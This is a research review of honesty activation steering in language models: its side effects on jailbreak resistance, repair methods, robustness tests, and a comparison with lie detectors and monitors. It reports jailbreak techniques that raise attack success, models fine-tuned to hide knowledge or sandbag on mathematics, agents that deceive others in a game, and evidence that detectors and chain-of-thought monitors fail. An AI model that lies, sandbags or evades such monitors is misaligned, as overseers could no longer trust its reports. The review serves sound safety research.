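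The harmful requests came from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. The researchers sent them unchanged, and then with two simple jailbreaks, one that dictates how the answer must begin and one that forbids wording typical of refusals.

Steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak. When a jailbreak was used, steering several behaviours raised the rate by more than 30 points. Across all the tests, the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50.

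The effect of steering towards a behaviour was hard to predict from the behaviour's name. Steering towards sycophancy and openness generally raised attack success, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made the models safer.

The angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor of changes in attack success. Li and colleagues computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then took its cosine with each steering vector. Vectors that pointed against refusal raised attack success, and vectors that pointed along it lowered it. With the jailbreak that dictates the opening, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between behaviours on five of the six models, though each model contributes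 only nine data points. The exception was Qwen 3B, where steering changed attack success by an average of 1.4 points, so there was little variation to explain.

The fitted lines imply that on Qwen 32B, at a multiplier of 1, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction would raise attack success about 19 points more than a perpendicular one. On Llama-2-7B, the difference would be under 4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive, but differences in vector length could account for some of the trend. The cosine ignores length, and a longer vector at the same angle moves the model further along the refusal direction.

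False refusals moved the opposite way. On the Qwen models, steering towards self-awareness, which points against refusal, reduced refusals of harmless requests, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, sharply increased them. A developer whose honesty vector makes jailbreaks harder should therefore check whether it also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

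To test whether the overlap causes the change, the researchers removed each steering vector's component along the refusal direction. On the models larger than 3 billion parameters, this shrank the changes in attack success by only 15% to 25% on average. For example, the average change on Qwen 14B under the dictated-opening jailbreak fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

The overlap predicts the effect so well that it is odd that removing the overlap helps so little. Refusal probably involves several directions, as other work has found, and a vector that points against one may tend to point against the others. The measured cosine would then indicate overlap with all of them, but the subtraction would remove only the component along one. Later layers could also restore the removed component.

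### Safe until someone attacks

The most misleading case for a developer is a steered model that passes the usual safety test but fails under attack. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found this pattern in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024. They steered the models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

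To keep the model refusing harmful requests, the researchers included examples of such refusals in the training data and chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. They then tested 100 harmful requests, alone and then combined with each of 25 known jailbreak texts. The table gives their results for the plain difference of averages, the method closest to most honesty steering. The safety scores come from a model trained to detect harmful content, and higher scores are better.

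| Model | Answers harmless but suspicious requests | Safety score, ordinary harmful requests | Safety score, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering worked as intended, and refusals of ordinary harmful requests mostly held, though the 8-point drop on Llama-3.2-3B was statistically significant. Under jailbreaks, safety fell on every model, and by half on Llama-3.1-8B. The other four steering methods also lowered it on all four models, by 5 to 30 points. One of them, designed specifically to preserve real refusals, still lowered safety on Llama-3.1-8B by 25 points.

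Goyal and Daumé III looked for an explanation in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. A jailbreak text moves a harmful request close to the region that harmless requests occupy. The steering vector makes the model more likely to answer requests in that region, including disguised harmful ones. Adding ordinary harmful requests to the training data can't prevent this, because they lie outside that region.

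*Steering Externalities* had better results with a similar precaution, a compliance vector built from 50 harmless requests with answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. On Llama-3-8B without a jailbreak, the attack success rate was 5% with this vector and 36% with the original. Under the CoP attack, it was 76% with the new vector, 93% with the original and 73% with no steering. CoP already succeeded so often on the unsteered model that steering had limited room to raise the rate, so this result doesn't contradict those of Goyal and Daumé III.

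Their experiment is a hard case for steering because the vector is meant to make the model refuse less, which an honesty vector is not. They also steered against a kind of hallucination in which the model ignores a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. That vector is closer to truthfulness, but they didn't test its effect on refusals. It had a similar weakness, in that it worked in the standard test but made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

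### What this implies for honesty vectors

The evidence on neighbouring behaviours is mixed. In the March audit, steering away from a behaviour had roughly the opposite effect of steering towards it. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised attack success, so steering away from it should lower attack success. Sycophancy is closer to dishonesty than most of the nine behaviours are.

That symmetry doesn't hold for every model. In later tests on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three behaviours, one automated attack succeeded 30 points more often at a multiplier of 1.5 and 24 points more often at −1.5. Strong steering in either direction seems to weaken that model's refusals.

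Steering strength is a particular concern for Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector, because the strengths that ruined Llama-3.3-70B's ordinary answers may well damage its refusals too. Their blog post, *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, lists jailbreak vulnerability as a limitation, citing other researchers' findings, but doesn't report any test of how their own vector affects refusals.

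For an early warning before running any attacks, developers can compute the refusal direction from a few hundred prompts and measure its cosine with the honesty vector. A clearly negative value would be a reason to stop and rebuild the honesty vector. A value near zero would be less informative, because a single refusal direction accounted for little of the effect when Li and colleagues removed it.

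### Removing the part that weakens refusals

In August 2026, two of the audit's authors offered a repair. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that the part of a vector that damages safety is largely separate from the part that produces the intended behaviour. Instead of assuming that the standard refusal direction is the one to remove, their method, CAST, learns which direction b to subtract:

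v* = v − (b·v)b

Here b has length 1, and v* is the cleaned vector. Training adjusts b towards one goal under two constraints:

- On harmful requests, including jailbreaks, the model steered with v* should be at least as likely as the unsteered model to begin with refusal words such as "I cannot".
- On prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, its predictions must stay within a set distance of those under the original vector.
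- On harmless requests, refusal words must not become more likely than they are without steering.

The first item is the goal and the other two are constraints. Each constraint has a weight that grows while the current solution violates it and shrinks once the solution satisfies it, so the developer doesn't have to balance the three by hand. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), power-seeking and self-awareness on three models from 2024. Training used plain harmful requests and three fixed jailbreak texts. The tests added three automated attacks absent from training. The table shows attack success at a multiplier of 1, averaged over behaviours and attacks, with the worst combination in brackets.

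| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

After the repair, both Qwen models were harder to attack on average than they were without steering, and Llama's attack success rate came within a point of its unsteered level. The repair also worked on the unseen attacks and with stronger steering than it was trained for. At every tested strength, attack success averaged over the three behaviours was at most 5 points higher than the unsteered model's.

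The cleaned vectors kept most or all of their intended effect, averaging 105% of the original on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figure dropped to about 75% for steering towards the behaviours. Li and Kasneci interpret the values above 100% as a sign that the two parts of the vector partly compete. These values may instead come from rescaling. The general form of their method stretches the cleaned vector back to its original length, which would strengthen whatever remains.

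False refusals hardly changed on everyday requests. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the cleaned vectors increased false refusals by up to about 4 points compared with the original vectors, with the largest increases on Llama. The original vectors had made Llama refuse these requests less often than usual, so the cleaned vectors mostly returned it to normal. Compared with no steering, the largest increase was 3.2 points.

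The constraints are essential. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, removing the limit on false refusals raised their rate by 13 points. Removing both constraints gave the lowest attack success, but it raised false refusals by 50 points and made the model useless for its intended purpose. Lower attack success is therefore hard to interpret without the false-refusal rate.

CAST has not been shown to work for honesty. The closest behaviour Li and Kasneci tried is sycophancy, in a supplementary check, and they added every vector at all token positions, as in uniform steering. A selective method also uses the honesty direction to choose which tokens to steer, so a developer would probably want to keep the original direction for that choice and use the cleaned vector only for the steering itself.

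Another repair, *OPIUM*, needs no training. It optimises a new vector to keep the wanted effect while matching a safer model's activations on the prompts where the original vector fails. It targets both weakened safety and false refusals, but it would face the same difficulty with honesty as CAST. If an honesty vector works partly by making the model less inclined to withhold information, then some of what makes it useful also makes it unsafe. In that case no choice of b would satisfy all three requirements, and the developer would have to accept either more lies or more successful jailbreaks.

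## Stress tests with the steering strength fixed

Researchers testing a steering vector usually try many layers and strengths and report the setting that worked best. A company has to choose one setting before release, and it then applies to every user, including those whose prompts look nothing like the ones the company tested.

Suppose steering with strength α = 1 removes 60% of the lies in customer-service chats but only 20% in role-play. With α = 2, it removes 60% in role-play but only 30% in customer service, because the stronger steering garbles some answers. A sweep that reports the best result for each kind of chat gives 60% for both. If the two kinds are equally common, a company that uses one strength for both gets an average of 40% with α = 1 or 45% with α = 2.

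On Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues' 90% coherence rule for picking the steering strength allowed the two settings that ruined the model's ordinary answers. Their coherence score measures fluency, structure and grammar, so a fluent but unhelpful answer can pass.

### Three gates

A benchmark from March 2026 tests steering under this constraint. Its developers choose a layer and a strength on held-out questions and then keep them fixed. They used six models: three versions of Llama 2, two first-generation Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B. The four steering methods each add a single vector at one layer, but they compute it differently:

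- CAA, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, averages the differences between contrasting examples.
- PCA takes the direction along which those differences vary most.
- TopPC is a variant of PCA that draws on deeper layers.
- The probe method trains a linear classifier and pushes at right angles to its boundary, much as Herbster and colleagues do.

The chosen strength was 1 for CAA on every model. For the other methods it was 20 on most models and 2 on Gemma 7B.

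Every question has two possible answers, one of which matches a target behaviour such as hallucination, refusal or a survival instinct. A method has to pass three gates:

1. **Control:** The average probability of the target answer must reach 70% and rise by at least 15 points, and accuracy must rise by at least 5 points. The effect must also be similar across questions, with a variance of at most 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14 points).
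2. **Capability:** Accuracy on general tests may fall by at most 2 points.
3. **Robustness:** When the prompt changes, the probability of the target answer must stay at or above 80% of its original value, even under the worst change.

Goyal and Daumé III divide their tests similarly. Unlike the three gates, their tests also check whether steering preserves related behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests.

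### The hallucination results

The table shows how often each model picked the target answer on the hallucination questions.

| Model | No steering | CAA | Probe | PCA | TopPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58% | 84% | 88% | 28% | 28% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58% | 58% | 70% | 50% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 56% | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| Gemma 7B | 72% | 88% | 78% | 72% | 74% |

The test questions come from Panickssery and colleagues, who treat the hallucinated answer as the target, so a higher score here probably means that steering is better at making the model hallucinate, not at making it honest. The score still tests how well steering controls the model, but a vector that increases hallucination may not reduce it equally well when reversed.

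The first row is also suspect. All 15 accuracies, probabilities and variances for Llama-2-7B-Chat are identical to those for corrigibility. PCA also scores 28% on the original questions, but between 62% and 72% under the prompt changes, and 73% when the developers recompute the vector from a tenth of the data. Using less data shouldn't improve a vector by 45 points. Someone probably copied the row from the corrigibility results by mistake.

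If so, the drop to 28% is still a failure, but on a different behaviour. One possible cause is that the vector pushed the model backwards, since PCA finds a line through the activations without determining which end is the target behaviour.

The other rows show smaller effects, and no method works best everywhere. CAA gained 16 points on Gemma 7B and nothing on Llama-2-13B-Chat, where the probe method gained 12. The scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 questions per behaviour, so a difference of a few points means little.

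CAA did the least harm to general ability. On average over all eight behaviours, it changed none of Llama-2-7B-Chat's four capability scores by more than a point. The probe method lowered reading comprehension by about 10 points and MMLU by 5, and PCA lowered reading comprehension by about 20 points and MMLU by 14.

The developers attribute the probe method's losses to its overlap with directions that matter for general ability. But in their comparison on refusal, the overlap scores were almost the same, 0.086 for the probe method and 0.078 for CAA. A simpler explanation is that the probe method shifted the activations much further, about 64 times as far as CAA by the benchmark's measure. Both methods brought the target answer to the same average probability, 77%.

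### Role prompts, relabelled choices, translation and encoded text

The developers then changed the prompts without retuning the steering. They told the model in a role prompt that an AI governance body was evaluating steering vectors, and in another prompt they told it never to coordinate with other AI systems and always to side with humans. In other tests, they labelled the choices 1 and 2 instead of A and B, translated the questions into Chinese, or encoded them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

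The next table shows the average probability of the target answer for CAA on the refusal questions. Refusal is the only behaviour with results for every change.

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, original prompt | 65% | 67% | 62% | 42% |
| Steering, original prompt | 77% | 75% | 66% | 58% |
| Steering, vector from 10% of the data | 80% | 74% | 66% | 57% |
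| Steering, role prompt | 80% | 86% | 61% | 62% |
| Steering, imposed rule | 63% | 75% | 55% | 48% |
| Steering, choices relabelled | 79% | 77% | 61% | 56% |
| Steering, Chinese | 72% | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| Steering, Base64 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 48% |

Relabelling the choices made little difference to three of the models. Translation lowered Llama-2-13B-Chat's score by 8 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 10, but raised Gemma 7B's by 2. Results on the hallucination questions were also mixed. With the role prompt, CAA's accuracy fell from 88% to 80% on Gemma 7B but rose from 56% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B.

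Base64 encoding brought every model to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The developers take this as evidence that the steering is brittle, but models this small probably can't decode Base64 reliably, and a vector can't steer the answer to a question the model hasn't decoded.

A more general problem is that the changed prompts have no unsteered scores. The role prompt may itself make Llama-2-13B-Chat refuse more, in which case the rise to 86% is not evidence about the vector. A score could also hold steady even if the vector had stopped working.

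The developers tested CAA and the probe method on four models against all three gates, for refusal only. All eight combinations failed the control gate, some narrowly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA raised the probability by 12 points, short of the required 15, and its effect also varied too much between questions. On all four models, CAA passed the capability gate and the probe method failed it.

Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate. Its score fell from 58% to 48%, which is 83% of the original value. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA's score fell from 77% to 51%, or 66% of the original, and failed. Gemma's pass means little, because both scores ended near chance and Gemma's started closer to it. Without the Base64 test, seven of the eight combinations would have passed. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that uniform steering often has weak effects than it is that ordinary changes of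 wording destroy those effects.

### The same push has different effects

The developers argue that steering often has effects that depend on the prompt and doesn't move the model into a stable new state. To test this, they measured how steering changed the activations for each prompt, averaged those changes, and took the cosine between each change and the average. If every cosine were 1, steering would have changed the activations in the same direction for every prompt.

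For CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the value was only about 0.26. CAA added the same vector each time, so later layers must have transformed it differently depending on the prompt, which supports the diagnosis.

In another case, they gave Llama-2-13B-Chat encoded questions and steered it with the probe method. The value rose from 0.60 to 0.91, but the target answer fell to chance. Encoded questions may look alike to a model that can't read them. A stable shift inside the model is therefore not enough to control its answers, and developers can't replace behavioural tests with measurements of activations.

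### Vectors that push some answers the wrong way

Unreliable steering was already a known problem. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets, including TruthfulQA, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they subtracted the model's raw score for the other answer from its raw score for the target answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They defined the question's steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to these differences.

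The average slope can be positive even when the vector pushes some answers the wrong way. For example, slopes of 2 and −1 on two questions average to 0.5. On several datasets, the vector pushed the answer the wrong way for almost half of the questions. One trivial cause was that some vectors worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, even though the training data used both letters equally often.

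Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts for or against the target behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked well with the new ones too (rank correlation 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen). They transferred somewhat worse when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved. That is a concern for honesty steering, because a prompt that makes an honest model lie changes its behaviour a great deal. But the link between behaviour change and worse transfer was weak, and Herbster and colleagues' vector carried over to MASK.

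Rewriting the training prompts may not help much. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven kinds of training prompt on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting vectors had different directions but performed similarly overall, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all of them. Other steering methods can be unreliable too. *Steering off Course* tested three on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that their effectiveness varied substantially.

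### Choosing the layer from geometry

Some of the search for an operating point can be skipped. Braun found that steering works better when the activations of positive and negative examples are well separated along the steering direction. The discriminability index measures this:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the two groups' average positions along the direction, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4.

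*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, November 2026) used d′ to choose layers in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 steered runs per behaviour. Searching only the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15 runs, and on multiple-choice questions achieved a median of 97% of the full search's improvement. It also worked for written answers. With vectors averaged over all the tokens of an answer, as in the honesty vector of Herbster and colleagues, the median was 100%.

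This partly answers whether separation statistics can replace a full layer sweep, a question that *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* leaves open. But d′ doesn't indicate how strongly to steer, so Hundia and colleagues still had to try all five strengths at each layer. Their five behaviours didn't include honesty. The closest was hallucination, which they steered towards, and it was the main exception on multiple-choice questions, with the shortcut reaching 76% on Gemma 2 9B compared with 96% for the full search.

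They also tested how well an answer's position along the steering direction predicts whether it shows the target behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, this worked almost perfectly for three behaviours and barely better than chance for the other two. On written answers, the results were inconsistent. Selective honesty steering uses a similar measurement of each token to decide when to steer. Herbster and colleagues found that individual honest and dishonest tokens separate well on their training scenarios, but the boundary still needs testing on other kinds of text.

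### Selective honesty steering in an unfamiliar game

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a stress test of selective honesty steering. The researchers took the vector that Herbster and colleagues built for Qwen3.6-27B, kept it at layer 32, and used target-projection steering in a new game. (Two researchers worked on both papers.) Four AI agents choose between three rooms with food and one "death room", and food is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. Only the steered agent knows which room is deadly. It is told that its knowledge is secret and that it should maximise its score, but it isn't told to deceive.

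Each condition had 49 games. Games in which the agent stayed silent while others were in danger count as deceptive.

| Steering | Steered agent deceptive | Another agent entered the death room | Steered agent had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| α = 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| α = 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| α = 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| α = 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |

With this method, α = 0 still steers, because it moves every dishonest-looking token to the honest average.

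The result is impressive because the vector came from scenarios about admitting past mistakes, but it depends heavily on steering strength. A company that chose α = 12 to protect general ability would have cut deception by more than half, but another agent would still have entered the death room in most games. The zero at α = 36 is also uncertain, because 49 games without deception are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

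Casey and colleagues found no sign that steering impaired play, but their 300-character limit on the agent's private notes probably hid some damage. When they replayed games without the limit, the notes became more repetitive as α increased. Adversarial honesty training, a form of fine-tuning, reduced deception to 6% on the same model, so the game results don't show that steering is the better choice.

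### A fixed-strength test for honesty

The March benchmark can't show whether selective honesty steering is reliable enough to deploy. Its models date from 2023 and 2024, each answer is a single letter, and none of its methods steers only selected tokens. The game tests a current model in free conversation, but it varies only the steering strength, not the setting.

A better test would choose the layer, strength, boundary and token positions using one set of conversations, then keep them unchanged on MASK and the disclosure scenarios. It would vary the operator's wording, the persona, the language and the length of the conversation. It would include encoded text only if the unsteered model could read it.

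Each change would need its own unsteered run. Suppose a model lies on 40 of 100 English items without steering and on 16 with it, so steering removes 60% of the lies. In Chinese, it lies on 30 of 100 without steering and on 24 with it, so steering removes only 20%. Comparing only the steered scores, 16 and 24, would make the loss look much smaller. The margin of error also depends on the number of items. For a measured lie rate of 20%, it is about 11 points with 50 items and under 4 with 500.

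Selective steering can also fail because the boundary misses dishonest tokens or because steering them doesn't change the answer. Researchers could tell these failures apart by repeating each test with every token steered. If steering every token removes the lies and selective steering doesn't, the boundary needs recalibrating. If neither does, the problem is more likely the vector, the layer or the strength. The same runs should include ordinary requests in every language and persona, and researchers should count the tokens steered, because a boundary that works on English prompts might flag most of an honest answer in Chinese.

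## Comparison with output monitoring, and what developers use in practice

A company can monitor a model's outputs for lies instead of steering the model toward honesty. Monitoring flags suspected lies but leaves the text unchanged, while steering changes the text without alerting the company. If an always-on vector stops a support chatbot from hiding product defects, customers benefit, but the company may never find out that its model tends to hide defects, and so may never fix the training that caused it.

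Conditional steering combines monitoring with steering by applying the steering vector only when a detector raises a flag. Whether a flag triggers steering or staff review, the results depend heavily on how often the detector is wrong.

### What each error costs

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 100 of which are lies, and a detector catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers. It flags 80 lies and 99 honest answers, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. If a share p of all answers are lies, and the detector catches a share t of the lies and wrongly flags a share f of the honest answers, the share of flags that are correct is

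pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This gives 45% in the example. If only 10 of the 10,000 answers were lies, it would be 7%, with exactly the same detector.

| | Flag triggers review | Flag triggers steering |
|---|---|---|
| 80 lies caught | Staff see the lie, perhaps after the user does | User gets a new answer, which may still be false |
| 20 lies missed | Lie reaches the user | Lie reaches the user |
| 99 false alarms | Staff waste a few minutes on each | User may get a worse answer |

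Reviewing all 179 flags at five minutes each takes about 15 hours. Steering takes no staff time, but it doesn't fix every lie it acts on. If it corrects half of the 80 flagged lies, 60 lies still reach users. The harm to the 99 honest answers depends on the method. At the strengths Herbster and colleagues used on Llama-3.3-70B, mirror-projection steering would make these answers slightly worse on average, while target-projection steering would spoil most of them.

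The best threshold therefore depends on what the flag does. A looser threshold might catch 95 lies but also flag 990 honest answers. Reviewing those would take about 90 hours, which is a lot of work to catch 15 more lies. That many false alarms could be acceptable if the flag only triggered gentle steering. Always-on steering is the extreme case, since it steers all 9,900 honest answers.

### How demanding the example is

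Catching 80% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate is harder than it sounds. Most studies report AUROC, which averages over all possible thresholds, but a company has to pick one. If the detector's scores for lies and for honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width, AUROC determines the catch rate:

t = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(f))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table shows the results for the 10,000 answers with f = 1%.

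| AUROC | Lies caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 46% |

Real scores are messier than this, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But they show that a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, which looks good in a paper, can miss most of the lies.

### Familiar lies and new ones

By the rough guide, the fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues would catch about half of the lies of familiar kinds (AUROC 0.95) but fewer than one in ten of the new kinds (0.70 to 0.75). On the new kinds, the detectors did only slightly better than asking the same model whether it had lied.

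Most of the detectors' improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and mixing several kinds of lie in the training data didn't make them better at recognising other kinds. Detection carried over to lies that were superficially similar to the training examples. Detectors trained on models that denied having an ability also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never did.

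Some of the apparent failures may be labeling errors. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. In other cases there may be no lie to detect. In one setting, a star marks a wrong answer, and the model picks that answer and gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause of the choice. If so, the model isn't concealing anything, and an honesty vector couldn't make it reveal the cause either.

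### Lies with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions they were known to get right, under 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The detectors work as follows:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt.
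- A standard probe reads the activations of the answer and averages over its tokens.
- A "did you lie?" probe asks the model that question and reads the activations at its yes or no, so it can work even if the model denies lying.
- An unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation and looks for a telltale pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

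All four did better on more capable models. This is good news for monitoring, though only for lies that a prompt encourages.

The harder test used 13 models fine-tuned to hide something. One kind treats the user as female. When translating "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved this way in 78% of such tests. A group of models that hid their ability at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new mathematics questions.

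The next table shows the median balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 85% | 52% |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The judge scored 82% on the trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only conversations in which the written reasoning revealed the model's belief.

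The standard probe failed partly because its threshold was set on ordinary conversations and didn't suit these models. Its scores still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. For the same reason, steering triggered by this probe would rarely switch on. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Cooney and colleagues re-ran an earlier probe study that had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected how its code set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

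Balanced accuracy doesn't show the false alarm rate, which is the number a company most needs. A detector that scores 82% could catch 65% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate, or 82% of lies with an 18% false alarm rate. Among the 10,000 answers, the first detector would flag 99 honest answers and the second would flag 1,782.

The judge's advantage may not last either. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, reports that better base models and some architecture changes improve a model's unwritten reasoning. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what they write. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. Activation monitors and steering vectors don't depend on written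 reasoning.

### Judges that know the answer

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector for models from three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some of the models had been fine-tuned to lie in particular styles. EleutherAI, a research organisation, led for most of the month and finished second on the public leaderboards. According to its retrospective, its best text-only detector reached a mean AUROC of 0.926, and adding access to the model's internals raised this to 0.945.

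The text detector uses a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the model's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of plain claims. Finally, it decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped the second time.

This is close to fact-checking, and EleutherAI tested how far a judge can get that way. The researchers took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same reply to all of them, a statement that it didn't know the answer. The reply is a lie for the first 60 and honest for the rest. Three judges still told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from similar text, so they tend to be able to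 answer the same questions.

A monitor of this kind would catch a model that lies about the capital of Honduras. It would be much less useful if a company's chatbot lied about why the company recalled a medicine, because the judge has no access to the real reason unless it is in the conversation. Honesty steering doesn't need a second model that has the facts, which is one of its stronger advantages. This advantage would also matter if the monitored model had much more knowledge than the judge.

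EleutherAI's probes did badly outside their training data. All five that the team tested across a wide range of datasets scored significantly below chance on at least one dataset, giving honest answers higher deception scores than lies. This wastes reviewers' time when the probe is used as a monitor. It would be worse if the probe triggered steering, because the system would alter honest answers and leave lies unchanged. The team's final detector used a probe only when the model had used tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

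The contest left little room for improvement on one of its two validation datasets, where the organisers' basic judge already scored 0.961. Most of the example lies were short false statements about general knowledge, while a deployed agent is more likely to mislead by leaving something out of a report.

### Catching a lie and correcting it

A single direction in a model's activations might both detect a lie and correct it. In the 2026 post *Caught and Corrected*, Glover, the founder of CapSen AI, built one from lies that models told without being prompted to lie. In each of 48 scenarios, the model discovers an awkward fact, such as a defect in a product it is selling, and someone asks about it. A language model graded about 6,900 answers for honesty. For detection, Glover subtracted the average activation of the honest answers from that of the deceptive ones, and for steering, Glover did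 the reverse.

Glover tested the steering by adding an explicit order to hide the problem. Without steering, at most 7% of answers were honest, and adding an instruction to answer honestly raised this to at most 11%.

| Model | Detection (AUROC) | Honest answers with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.92 | 88% |

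These effects are very large, and they add to Luikham's evidence that vectors for instructed and self-chosen lies overlap. They don't quite show that the same direction works for both detection and steering on every model. Glover tried four steering vectors, and on the 12B and 27B models the best one came from grades of falsehood alone, so the 89% and 99% figures may be results of steering with that vector rather than with the detector's direction.

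The detection scores are also higher than a deployed system would achieve. Glover ranked each scenario's lies only against honest answers from the same scenario, to keep differences between prompts from affecting the result, but a deployed detector needs a single threshold for all conversations. Even without adjusting for this, the rough guide gives catch rates of 18% to 63% at 1% false alarms. Combining the probe with a monitor that reads the text raised the AUROC to between 0.89 and 0.99, because the probe tends to miss outright falsehoods and the text monitor tends to miss omissions.

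One of Glover's examples shows that an honesty score can miss exaggeration caused by steering. When a customer asks about a battery that loses about 40% of its capacity in six months, the unsteered 4B model praises the battery. The steered model admits the defect but adds that the battery "degrades completely" and that the problem is "unfixable". The grader gives this answer a perfect honesty score, although a shop would rightly object to the exaggeration. At a higher steering strength, the model produces incoherent text about having to cover something up.

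Glover proposes a circuit breaker that steers only when the probe flags an answer, but didn't test it. The separate results for the probe and for steering don't show how well the combination would work, because the steering test used answers from a model told to lie, not answers that a probe had flagged. The system would also have to hold back each finished answer until the probe had checked it, because the probe averages over the whole answer and a probe on the last token of the prompt did no better than chance. In the example with 179 flags, the system would rewrite fewer than 2% of answers, but every user would have to wait for the check.

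The probe couldn't then confirm that the correction had worked. Steering moves the activations along the same direction that the probe measures, so the probe would probably classify the new answer as honest regardless of its content. A separate text monitor would have to check the new answer. The company should also keep the flagged draft, because discarding it would destroy the evidence that the model tried to lie.

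### Showing a judge the honest version

Steering can also help a monitor without changing what users see. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 2B write a second, honesty-steered version of each answer, which a judge used for comparison when scoring the original. They call the method JUSSA.

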